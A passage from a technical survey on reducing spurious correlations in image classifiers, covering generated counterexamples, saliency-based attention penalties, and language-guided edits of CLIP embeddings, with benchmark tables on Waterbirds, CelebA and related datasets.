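| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0 | 225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 450 | 225 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 450 | 225 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0 | 225 |

Filling the gaps with generated images gives each of the four groups 475 images, so the background alone no longer predicts the bird. But every generated image with water shows a landbird, while nearly every real image with water shows a waterbird. A classifier that uses only the background and the generator's fingerprint gets 1,850 of the 1,900 training images right, or 97.4%. On real test images, it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

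With equal numbers, the background says nothing about the bird in the generated images, and the fingerprint does not favor either label. The real photographs still have their original correlation, however, so a classifier could use the bird in generated pictures and the background in real ones. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no set of added images avoids this completely. If $Y$ is the label, $B$ the background and $G$ the source (real or generated), then

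$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

for every possible addition, provided that the classes favor different backgrounds in the real data. The reason is simple: adding generated images does not change the statistics of the real ones.

The theorem shows that the cue is available to a classifier. Qraitem and colleagues used SpuCo Animals, which has two classes of dogs and two of birds, to test whether a classifier relies on it, with the same number of generated images for each method. They also tried training on balanced generated images first and real images afterwards, so that the two sources never appear together. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

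| Training data | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 | – |
| Generated images fill the gaps | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Equal numbers for every group | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6 | 89.2 |

Filling the gaps gave the lowest accuracy on generated test images, as expected if the classifier had learned to combine the background with the fingerprint. Heat maps also showed that the models trained on mixed data used a generated dog's three toes, where a real dog would have four. Filling the gaps still raised accuracy on real images by 29 points, so the fingerprint weakened the correction but did not cancel it.

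Adding equal numbers of generated images to every group did worse, when tested on real images, than adding them only to underrepresented groups, though both results varied widely between runs. Equal numbers are more useful as a control than as a remedy, because any gain that remains can't come from the classifier treating the generator's artifacts as a sign of the label. A second control is to test the classifier on generated images of every group. If it labels a generated waterbird on water as a landbird, it is probably relying on those artifacts.

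Keeping the two sources apart leaves the original correlation in the real data, so the classifier can relearn the shortcut in the second stage. Adding group DRO or balanced sampling in that stage gave about 3 more points.

More recent studies suggest that the difference between real and generated images still matters. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers recognized generated images more easily than matched real ones, which suggests that the generated images were too typical to be of much use in training. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 generated scans, balanced across demographic groups, to different amounts of real data. The generated scans made the classifier worse when there were only 500 real scans, but when added to the full real dataset they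 raised the score for the worst subgroup from 0.17 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) found that traditional augmentation accounted for most of the largest gains when all methods had the same number of training steps. A fair comparison of methods for correcting a described shortcut should therefore hold both the number of training steps and the number of images constant.

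### When the generator shares the correlation

Image generators learn from pictures in which dog sleds usually appear with dogs. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion usually drew dogs when asked for a dog sled, and often did so even when the prompt said "without a dog". So they fitted the generator to edited pictures instead of relying on the prompt, but it still sometimes added dogs.

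Editing has the same problem. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text prompt does not specify which features depend on each other, so the model relies on correlations in its training data, and even small edits can cause unwanted changes.

Qraitem and colleagues made smiling correlate with gender in CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images. Training first on generated images with the same correlation as the real data raised it to 69.6%, and training first on balanced ones raised it to 82.3%. So generated images that kept the correlation were enough for nearly half of the 23-point gain, and the rest depended on the balance. That remainder could be lost if the generator doesn't follow its prompts.

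This control is more informative than prompts with only the class name, because the images in both conditions come from the same generator and differ mainly in whether they break the correlation. It still depends on the generator following its prompts, which people can check by counting how many images in a sample show the requested combination. If dogs appear as often in the generated dog-sled images as in the real ones, adding the generated images does not weaken the correlation. CLIP could count faster, but like the generator, it may associate dog sleds with dogs and so report dogs in images that have none.

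## Constraints on what a model attends to

Another group of methods penalizes the classifier for using the wrong part of an image, rather than changing the training data as reweighting and generated counterexamples do. Such a penalty could correct a shortcut even when the training set has no counterexamples. For example, it can teach a classifier to ignore the lake behind a waterbird without showing it a waterbird on land.

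### The gradient penalty

A saliency map, also called an attention map, scores each part of an input by how strongly it affects the model's output. One simple kind uses the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used input gradients in a training method. A person marks the irrelevant region of each image, and the loss grows when the output is sensitive to pixels in that region.

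Marking a region in every image takes even more work than labeling its group. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced the marked regions with a phrase. For a batch of $m$ images, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \lambda \sum_{u,v}\big(1 - A_i(u,v)\big)\left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial x_i(u,v)}\right|\right]$$

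The first term is the ordinary task loss. In the second, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's output, $A_i(u,v)$ is close to 1 where the classifier may use the pixel at $(u,v)$ and close to 0 where it should not, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two pixels both have a gradient of 0.5, one on the bird with $A = 0.9$ adds 0.05 to the sum, and one on the lake with $A = 0.1$ adds 0.45. Training can therefore lower the penalty most by making the output less sensitive to the lake.

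### From a phrase to a region

The method, GALS, gets the map $A_i$ from CLIP. GALS uses CLIP to compare each training image with "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird", and uses Grad-CAM to find the areas that raise the similarity. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the image network, so each map is a coarse 7 by 7 grid, which GALS stretches to the size of the image. It averages the maps for the two phrases. The classifier then trains with the penalty and does not need CLIP afterwards.

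CLIP only has to find the bird, which is easier than telling waterbirds from landbirds. When Petryk and colleagues had CLIP classify the birds without further training, its worst-group accuracy was 43.5%. The table gives the trained classifiers' worst-group accuracy in percent, with the mean over the four groups in parentheses. In the second version of Waterbirds, every training image follows the correlation. The Attention Branch Network learns its own attention map from the labels, without a phrase.

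| Training | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 (86.9) | 34.3 (69.8) |
| Equal weight for each class | 73.7 (86.7) | 34.8 (70.5) |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.0 (86.0) | 41.6 (72.2) |
| GALS | 76.5 (89.1) | 56.7 (79.7) |

When the training data included some counterexamples, GALS gained only 3.5 points over ordinary training, far less than group DRO gains with group labels. It gained 22 points when there were no counterexamples, and therefore no minority images for group reweighting to upweight. GALS did not need group labels, but Petryk and colleagues tuned it on validation images in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which a user with only correlated data would not have.

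Another GALS experiment tested whether the phrase determines what the classifier learns. When bird type and background are perfectly correlated, the same images and labels could also define a task of telling land from water. With phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" and a weaker penalty, GALS raised worst-group accuracy on this background task from 72.9% to 80.2%. On a picture that breaks the correlation, the correct answer for the background is wrong for the bird, so the two sets of phrases moved the classifier in opposite directions, which a general increase in robustness could not do.

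Results on ordinary photographs were more mixed. On five kinds of red meat, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2% with the phrase "a photo of meat". On photographs of people labeled by apparent gender, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women but fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men. This result is fairer, as Petryk and colleagues say, but the share of men classified as women also rose from 6.2% to 11.8%, so some of the improvement for women probably comes from predicting "woman" more often.

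### Guidance from a superclass

A superclass is a category above the labels in a task, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. In August 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, used it to divide a network's features in two. Their system, SupER, trains an encoder whose features should vary independently of one another. One classifier predicts the label from the first half of the features and another from the second half. With $M_{\text{rel}}$ and $M_{\text{irr}}$ as the saliency maps of these classifiers, training adds the penalty

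$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATT}} = \|A - M_{\text{rel}}\|^2 + \|(1 - A) - M_{\text{irr}}\|^2$$

where $A$ is CLIP's map for "a bird". This pushes information about the bird into the first half and information about everything else into the second. SupER then discards the second classifier. It uses $1 - A$ for the background instead of a phrase such as "not a bird" because CLIP handles negation badly.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from Liu and colleagues' own runs. The MetaShift training images show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with boats and surfboards. The test images show both animals with shelves.

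| Training | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | MetaShift, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| GALS | 75.4 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 86.5 | 62.1 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 87.2 | 56.5 | – |
| SupER | 84.4 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| ERM on birds with the background removed | 85.6 | 83.0 | – |

The last row gives a rough estimate of what a classifier could achieve without access to the background. SupER comes within 1.2 points of this estimate on one version of Waterbirds and within 3.3 points on the other. Group DRO and Correct-n-Contrast score 95%, above the estimate, so removing the background cannot fully explain their scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that such methods have overfitted to the benchmark.

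SupER has the clearest advantage when the training data is missing some groups entirely. On SpuCo Dogs, where 5% of the images break the correlation, it reached 69.7%, while group DRO with true labels reached 83.8%. GALS transferred poorly to MetaShift, where it scored below ordinary training in three of the four versions.

Both methods depend on CLIP finding the right region. When Liu and colleagues replaced "bird" with the accurate but vaguer "animal", SupER's worst-group accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the 95% version of Waterbirds and by 44.8 on the other, which would put it below ordinary training in both cases. "Waterfowl", which is wrong for most of the birds, lowered accuracy by less than one point. They think this is because CLIP produces similar maps for "waterfowl" and "bird". The description affects training only through the map, so its accuracy doesn't determine whether it works.

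### Describing what to ignore

Someone can describe what the classifier should attend to, as in "a photo of a bird", without knowing the shortcut. The same phrase excludes a lake, a boat and a watermark in the corner. It also excludes useful context, and it does nothing about a shortcut on the bird itself. Describing what the classifier should ignore requires discovering the shortcut first.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind Concept DRO) uses this second approach to correct CLIP itself. An object detector lists what appears in the images, and the method compares CLIP's accuracy with and without each object. A person then decides whether the object is spurious, since accuracy can also drop for legitimate reasons, as with taxis that are not yellow. For baby pacifiers in ImageNet,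 accuracy was 30.8% when no baby was in the picture, 69 points lower than when there was one.

To correct such a problem, Yang and colleagues retrain only the last step that places CLIP's images and text in their shared space. They add several losses of the form

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\langle a_i, b_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\langle a_i, b_{p'}\rangle/\tau} + \sum_{q} e^{\langle a_i, b_q\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

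Here $a_i$ is the vector of one example, $b_p$ and $b_{p'}$ are vectors from the same group, $b_q$ is one from a different group, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as vectors in the same group move closer together and those in different groups move apart. Some of the losses group vectors by class. Another groups them by the described attribute, so a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land belong to different groups. One version applies this last loss only to text vectors and needs no background labels on the training images. It is meant to separate the nearly identical class and attribute vectors that Setlur and colleagues describe.

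On Waterbirds, with the smaller of two CLIP networks, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with ERM and 77.5% with the new losses. But fine-tuning with CLIP's original loss, which contains no description of the background, reached 77.1%. With the larger network, both kinds of fine-tuning reached 89.7%, compared with 58.1% for ERM. Almost none of the gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore due to the description. With the smaller network, average accuracy fell from 93.5% with ERM to 84.7% with the new losses, so the abstract's claim that average accuracy matched ERM's is true only of the larger network.

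The pacifier experiment gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on pacifiers and water bottles, ERM and the new losses both reached 96.2% worst-group accuracy, though on very few test images. The description did change CLIP's saliency maps, which moved from the baby's face towards the pacifier.

### Explanations and attention in text models

For text, the equivalent of a region is a set of words. Models such as BERT build each word's vector from a weighted mixture of the others, and training can adjust these attention weights. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2022) trained a model to put more attention on words that appear in people's written explanations for the labels of SNLI pairs. Accuracy improved on SNLI and on other inference datasets, and the model paid more attention to the premise and less to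 punctuation.

More attention to the premise should help, since SNLI's shortcuts are concentrated in the hypothesis. But the same word is often both relevant and spurious. For example, a good explanation of why "She never drinks coffee" contradicts a premise about her morning coffee will mention "never". Directing attention to that word does not stop the model from treating it as a sign of contradiction in other examples.

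### Shortcuts without a region of their own

Images have the same problem when the shortcut and the relevant feature share pixels. Petryk and colleagues state that GALS works only for biases that can be separated from the relevant features pixel by pixel, and give judging a person's age when race is the confounding factor as an example where it does not. Similarly, if a classifier uses hair color to predict gender, the map for "a photo of a person" will usually include the hair. In the usual CelebA task, predicting hair color, the hair is the right region, but its length and style can still reveal the person's gender. A mask also cannot exclude a color tint, which covers the whole image, or texture, which lies on the object's surface, without excluding the object.

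Yang and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem with can openers, which CLIP recognized less well when no can was in the picture. Their losses with text vectors lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0%. They suggest that the metal parts of cans and openers look too similar to separate, and that openers vary widely.

SupER's results on such shortcuts are correspondingly modest. On portraits in which age correlates with gender, it reached 62.8% on the images that break the correlation, compared with 57.0% for ERM and 63.1% for Correct-n-Contrast. Liu and colleagues report results on CelebA and colored digits only for SupER combined with JTT, which beat JTT alone by 3.1 points on CelebA and 1.1 points on colored digits. They acknowledge that CLIP's guidance matters less in these cases.

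Their theory also supports keeping every feature of the object. For a linear model where either of two features might be the real cause of the label, they prove that using both minimizes the worst-case error, given enough data. The bound on that error contains the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features in training. This factor is about 10 for a correlation of 0.95 and 100 for 0.995, and there is no guarantee when the correlation is perfect. If a shortcut inside the object is very strongly correlated with the real cause, the classifier would therefore need much more data to learn which feature to use.

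Language can also guide training without a map. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026), Gowda, Jain and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Explicit guidance makes the similarities between image features resemble those between descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance inserts part of a pretrained language model, kept fixed during training, between the image network and its final layer. Neither method needs a description of the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent. The CelebA columns are for a gender task in which hair color is the shortcut. In the tinted set, each of ten classes had its own color in training.

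| Training | Tinted images | Women who are not blond | Blond men | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5 | 27.7 | 56.4 | 12.5 |
| Explicit guidance | 18.2 | 47.7 | 68.3 | 18.2 |
| Implicit guidance | 18.5 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 20.2 |

Both methods helped substantially with hair color, where a map would help little, but hardly at all with tint, where chance accuracy is 10%. Accuracy for waterbirds on land remained below the 60 to 75% that ordinary training reaches in several other studies. Gowda and colleagues describe some of these gains as increases of 66% or 94%, but these percentages are relative. Implicit guidance raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for waterbirds on land and by 26.1 points for women who are not blond.

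The controls suggest that much of the CelebA gain depends little on the content of the descriptions, although Gowda and colleagues attribute explicit guidance's gains to that content. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 72.1% with explicit guidance and to 68.9% when the descriptions were assigned to the wrong classes, so the wrong descriptions kept 70% of the gain. The content can contribute little in a two-class task. Images of the same class always have identical descriptions, so the text can change only the similarity between the two descriptions, and that single value cannot specify that the network should ignore hair color.

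### What a corrected map can show

These papers often support their claims with saliency maps whose focus has moved from the background to the object. Petryk and colleagues measured how often the highest point of the map fell on the bird. They used a separate saliency method that hides random parts of the image, which is a better test than checking the same gradients the penalty reduces. Yang and colleagues compared how well the maps for the correct and wrong classes overlap a box around the bird, where a score of 0.5 means both overlap it equally. The table lists both papers' scores beside worst-group accuracy, and Yang and colleagues' scores are for the worst group.

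| Test set and training | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Map score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation: ordinary | 34.3 | 46.5% on the bird |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation: Attention Branch Network | 41.6 | 26.0% on the bird |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation: GALS | 56.7 | 59.3% on the bird |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP: ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1 | 0.13 |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP: fine-tuning with the described background | 77.5 | 0.50 |
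| Waterbirds, larger CLIP: ERM | 58.1 | 0.68 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP: group DRO | 90.8 | 0.64 |

GALS improved both accuracy and how often the map fell on the bird, but the two did not always improve together. The Attention Branch Network was more accurate than ordinary training, although its map fell on the bird much less often. With the larger CLIP, group DRO and ERM had similar map scores but differed by 33 points in accuracy. The model with the low score of 0.13 scored about 0.1 for landbirds and 0.9 for waterbirds on either background, so the score depended on the bird's class and is not clear evidence of reliance on the background. Gowda and colleagues show maps centered on the bird for models that still misclassify about four in five waterbirds on land.

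The mismatch arises partly because late layers combine information from across the image. In a 7-by-7 map, a cell over the bird can carry information about the surrounding water. SupER also trains its maps to match CLIP's, so a map centered on the bird may show only that this matching succeeded.

Gradients can also miss a model's reliance on the background, because each one measures the effect of a small change to a single pixel. Suppose an image has 40,000 background pixels, each with a gradient of only 0.0001, and replacing a lake with a forest changes every one by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score for "waterbird". The score falls by $40{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.5 = 2$. If the score is the log-odds of "waterbird" and starts at 1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%. The gradient map would look almost blank over the lake, but a behavioral test that swapped the background would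 show that the prediction depended on it.

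## Editing image and text embeddings with language

An attention penalty can't isolate a shortcut that lies in the same pixels as the relevant feature, but the two may still be separate in CLIP's embeddings, the vectors it produces for images and texts. For example, hair color and gender can correspond to different directions in the embedding space even though a photograph shows both in the same hair. A phrase is enough to find such a direction, so one can edit the embeddings without training images and, in most of these methods, without changing the network.

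### Removing a direction

Let $t_w$ and $t_l$ be CLIP's text vectors for "water background" and "land background". Whatever the two phrases have in common cancels in their difference, which leaves a direction that runs from land to water:

$$s = \frac{t_w - t_l}{\|t_w - t_l\|}$$

Projection subtracts the part of a vector $z$ that lies along $s$:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot s)\,s$$

The result is orthogonal to $s$, so its dot products with $t_w$ and $t_l$ are equal. Multiplying $z$ by $P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ removes several directions at once, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions to remove.

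Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with a class direction $w = (1, 0)$ that runs from "landbird" to "waterbird" and a spurious direction $s = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so projection gives

$$w' = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

A picture's score for "waterbird" is the dot product of its vector with the class direction. Replacing land with water moves the vector along $s$. Each unit of movement used to add 0.6 to the score, and now it adds $0.64 \times 0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0$.

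But projection has reduced the squared length of the class direction from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. In general, the share removed is the squared cosine between the class direction and the direction projected out. A unit of evidence about the bird, along $(1, 0)$, now adds only 0.64 to the score. Scaling $w'$ back to length 1 raises this to 0.8, so if all directions are equally noisy, the bird's signal-to-noise ratio is 20% lower than before. Projection preserves all the task information only when the two directions are at right angles, which is unlikely in a model that has learned to associate waterbirds with water.

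### Choosing what to remove

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, remove the text vectors of the spurious prompts instead of the difference between them. They measured the cosine similarity between these prompts and the class prompts. The landbird prompt had a similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, and the waterbird prompt had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. The differences, 0.09 for landbird and 0.05 for waterbird, reflect the bias. All four values are high, which suggests that the prompts also share a good deal that is unrelated to the bias.

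Removing the whole vectors for two descriptions also removes the part they share. Suppose "water background" is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "land background" is $(0.8, -0.6)$. These two vectors span the plane, so removing both would reduce every vector in it to zero. Their difference points along $(0, 1)$, and removing only that direction keeps the first coordinate, which is the part they share.

Chuang and colleagues improve the projection with pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the background is gone, such as a landbird with a water background and a landbird with a land background. If there are $K$ pairs and $d_k$ is the difference between the two vectors of pair $k$, the calibrated matrix is

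$$P^* = P\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k d_k^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks a vector most in the directions in which the pairs differ most, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

In these methods a person names the background. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin et al., 2023) introduces RoboShot, which uses a language model to list the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, then projects the difference between the answers' embeddings out of the image vector. It also uses the language model to list true differences, such as a short or long beak, and strengthens the image vector's component along those.

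Adila and colleagues give the example of an image of a landbird over water, whose embedding has a water component of 0.7 and a landbird component of 0.3. Unedited CLIP classifies it as a waterbird. Suppose the language model's answers give an imperfect water direction, with a water component of 0.9 and a landbird component of 0.1. Removing this direction from the embedding changes its water component to −0.02 and its landbird component to 0.22, which is enough to correct the prediction. Strengthening a similarly imperfect beak direction then raises the landbird component to 0.43.

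The theory assumes that the underlying concepts are at right angles. Under this assumption, a perfect description removes only the spurious concept, and the expected remainder grows with the noise in the description. The theory therefore doesn't cover the overlap in the two-dimensional case, where even a perfect description removed 36% of the class direction.

Strengthening features is also risky because a language model's list of true characteristics can include spurious ones. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model asked what a mountain bike looks like included trees and a road in its answers. About 6% of the attributes used by two existing methods were spurious, and telling the language model to focus on the object itself lowered the share only from 6.06% to 5.76%. If RoboShot were given such an attribute as helpful, it would strengthen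 the shortcut. RoboShot's published algorithm needs only one step per direction, although Tian and colleagues say its computation grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, learn the projection instead of computing it. A language model lists likely spurious attributes for the class names and writes scene descriptions for every combination of class and attribute. PRISM then trains a matrix $P$ on their text vectors $t_{a,y}$, where $a$ is the attribute and $y$ the class. In simplified form, the loss is

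$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{a \neq a'}{\text{mean}}\big(1 - \langle Pt_{a,y},\, Pt_{a',y}\rangle\big) + \underset{y \neq y'}{\text{mean}}\,\max\big(0,\ \langle Pt_{a,y},\, Pt_{a,y'}\rangle - m\big)$$

The left term pulls together descriptions of the same bird on different backgrounds. The right term pushes apart different birds on the same background until their similarity falls below a margin $m$. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, uses the ordinary projection formula with the language model's attributes as the columns of $A$.

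### Accuracy after projection

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses, for two CLIP networks. ViT-L/14 is the larger one.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reported by Chuang and colleagues* | | | | |
| Unedited CLIP | 39.6 (77.3) | 75.9 (82.3) | 45.3 (84.4) | 72.8 (87.6) |
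| Plain projection | 48.1 (83.6) | 61.4 (86.4) | – | 71.1 (87.0) |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 (78.7) | 82.2 (84.4) | 68.8 (84.5) | 76.1 (86.2) |
| *Reported by Molahasani and colleagues* | | | | |
| Unedited CLIP | 38.3 (92.8) | 75.8 (82.4) | 36.4 (89.3) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| RoboShot | – | – | 45.2 (79.2) | 82.6 (85.5) |
| PRISM-mini | 62.0 (91.7) | 70.3 (79.2) | 69.5 (92.6) | 82.6 (84.4) |
| PRISM | 70.2 (91.9) | 83.3 (89.0) | 84.2 (93.6) | 84.0 (86.9) |

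The table omits plain projection on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 because its score is in doubt. Chuang and colleagues report 61.4%, but their worst-group, average and gap figures for this setting are identical to those they report for CelebA with ResNet-50. Molahasani and colleagues list 45.3%.

Average accuracies from the two papers are not comparable either. The unedited ResNet-50 has nearly the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in both, but its average accuracy is 77.3% in Chuang and colleagues' paper and 92.8% in the other. Molahasani and colleagues copied the calibrated projection's score from the first paper and compared it with their own baseline, so the projection appears to lose 14.1 points of average accuracy, although it gains 1.4 points over the first paper's baseline.

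Plain projection is unreliable. With ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 14.5 points, even though the prompts correctly named gender as the shortcut. PRISM-mini uses the same formula but did better than plain projection, by 9 points on CelebA and 14 on Waterbirds. It also projects the image vectors, but this cannot change the predicted class, because once the class vectors have no component along $s$, the image's component along $s$ does not affect the scores. Most of the difference between the two methods must therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

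PRISM depends even more clearly on its descriptions. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% when GPT-4o wrote them, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. Unedited CLIP reached 72.8%, so using the DeepSeek or Llama descriptions lowered accuracy.

PRISM's gain may not come from removing the background, because the right term of its loss also separates the classes. This makes $P$ partly a bird classifier trained on sentences, which is consistent with the rise in average accuracy on Waterbirds. A useful control would train $P$ on sentences that pair the same birds with irrelevant attributes, such as the time of day. PRISM also needs a margin and a learning rate, and choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires labeled images, so the method works without image data only once these settings have been chosen.

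### Removing part of a direction

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat full removal of a social attribute, such as gender, as one end of a scale. They use a language model to insert each group into the prompt in several ways ("a photo of a male doctor", "a photo of a man doctor"), average the vectors for each group, and use the differences between these averages as the directions to remove.

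Let $p$ be the length of a unit vector's component along these directions and $q$ the length of the rest. The edited vector also has length 1, with a spurious component of length $\alpha$. Full removal means $\alpha = 0$, and $\alpha = p$ leaves the vector as it was. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but moves the vector further from the original. Lian and colleagues choose the value at which the two costs are the same fraction of their maximum:

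$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - q\sqrt{E^2 - p^2}}{E^2 + q^2}, \qquad E = p + \frac{1-q}{p}$$

In the two-dimensional case, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, which gives $\alpha^* = 0.24$. The edit keeps 40% of the spurious component, which raises the cosine similarity between the edited and original vectors to 0.92, compared with 0.80 after full removal.

The guarantee limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this bound concerns geometry, not accuracy. It can also be very loose. If the image vector had the same overlap as the class direction in this example, the bound would allow cosine similarity to change by 0.8, enough to reverse most predictions.

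The table gives the experimental results as percentages. The recognition gap is the difference in how often CLIP correctly recognizes hair color between groups defined by gender and age. Retrieval is how often the right picture is among the first five results. Gender skew is how far the shares of men and women in the search results differ from those in the collection. The last column shows how often an image generator drew the gender named in the prompt, for five occupations on which it did badly.

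| Method | Hair color, F1 score | Recognition gap | Retrieval | Gender skew in retrieval | Requested gender drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 54.0 | 45.0 | 91.0 | 20.3 | 75.4 |
| Plain projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 84.4 | 14.1 | 53.4 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| Closed-form method | 56.5 | 40.1 | 90.4 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

Partial removal preserved nearly all the useful information. After plain projection, the generator drew the requested gender only about half the time, which shows that full removal can stop a model from following a user's request for the attribute. But partial removal reduced the recognition gap by only 5 points, and RoboShot reduced it as much. Lian and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so their results cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

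The choice of language model made almost no difference here because someone has already named the attribute and the language model only has to rephrase a prompt. The choice matters more in PRISM, which relies on the language model to guess the shortcut.

### The gap between image and text vectors

All these methods take a direction from text and assume that it means the same thing for images. But CLIP puts a photograph and its caption in different places, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2025) measured this gap on 10,000 captioned photographs. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between a photograph and its caption was 1.18, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

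The gap matters less if it is the same for every pair, so that an image vector is roughly its caption's vector plus a constant $g$. The constant cancels in a difference:

$$(t_w + g) - (t_l + g) = t_w - t_l$$

This is another reason to remove differences instead of whole text vectors. But the gap is only partly constant. The gaps for individual pairs had an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap, so the constant part accounts for only about half of the squared length ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). The method works to the extent that the other half is unrelated to the class and the shortcut.

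Molahasani and colleagues tested whether text and images carry the same bias by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in different places. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for the descriptions and 38.3% for photographs, and they conclude that the biases are similar. Results for individual groups were less similar, and in one group CLIP correctly classified 87.6% of the photographs but only 33.1% of the descriptions. A correction fitted to sentences may therefore target a somewhat different bias from the one in the images.

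### Training on sentences

If text vectors can stand in for image vectors, researchers can also supply the training examples a dataset lacks by writing sentences. Describing a waterbird in a forest is easier than obtaining a photograph of one, and it avoids the errors that image generators make when editing pictures. DrML (Zhang et al., 2023) uses sentences in place of images to find and correct the errors of a classifier that takes CLIP's vectors as input.

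The modality gap $g$ shifts a linear classifier's scores on images. A classifier with weights $w$ gives a sentence with embedding $t$ the score $w \cdot t$ and the matching image a score of about $w \cdot t + w \cdot g$. If $w \cdot g$ is large, the classifier favors one class for all images, even if it does well on sentences. The shift disappears when $w$ is perpendicular to $g$.

TLDR extends the idea to image classifiers that don't use CLIP. Park and colleagues fit a linear map from CLIP's image vectors to the classifier's features, constrained to send $g$ to zero, so that it maps a text vector close to the features of a matching image. They generate up to 200 words for each class and each kind of background, and use them in sentences for every group. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on the mapped text vectors of these sentences instead of on group-balanced images.

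The table gives results for a network called ViT-B/16, as worst-group accuracy in percent with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.0 (98.5) | 48.5 (95.5) | 7.1 (75.7) |
| Group DRO | 89.9 (97.5) | 90.2 (93.5) | 29.6 (46.4) |
| Last-layer retraining on images | 90.1 (96.9) | 72.3 (79.3) | 36.5 (45.4) |
| TLDR | 90.0 (92.2) | 81.8 (88.6) | 24.7 (46.8) |

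Using sentences worked as well as using images on Waterbirds, better on CelebA and worse on SpuCo Animals. With the more common ResNet-50, TLDR reached 92.1% on Waterbirds and 85.4% on CelebA, while last-layer retraining on images reached 92.9% and 88.3%. TLDR still uses validation images with group labels to choose its settings.

The exact treatment of the gap mattered little. When Park and colleagues dropped the constraint and added the average gap to each text vector, ResNet-50 lost about 1 point on each test set. The way they combined class and background had a more visible effect in plots of the vectors. CLIP's vectors for single sentences such as "a photo of a girl with golden hair" hardly separated groups that share a class. Averaging the vectors of "a photo of a girl" and "a photo of golden hair" separated them much better, so TLDR uses averages where DrML uses single sentences.

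Training on text can also correct CLIP itself. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) reports higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than the other image-free methods it compares.

### Whether larger models remove the need

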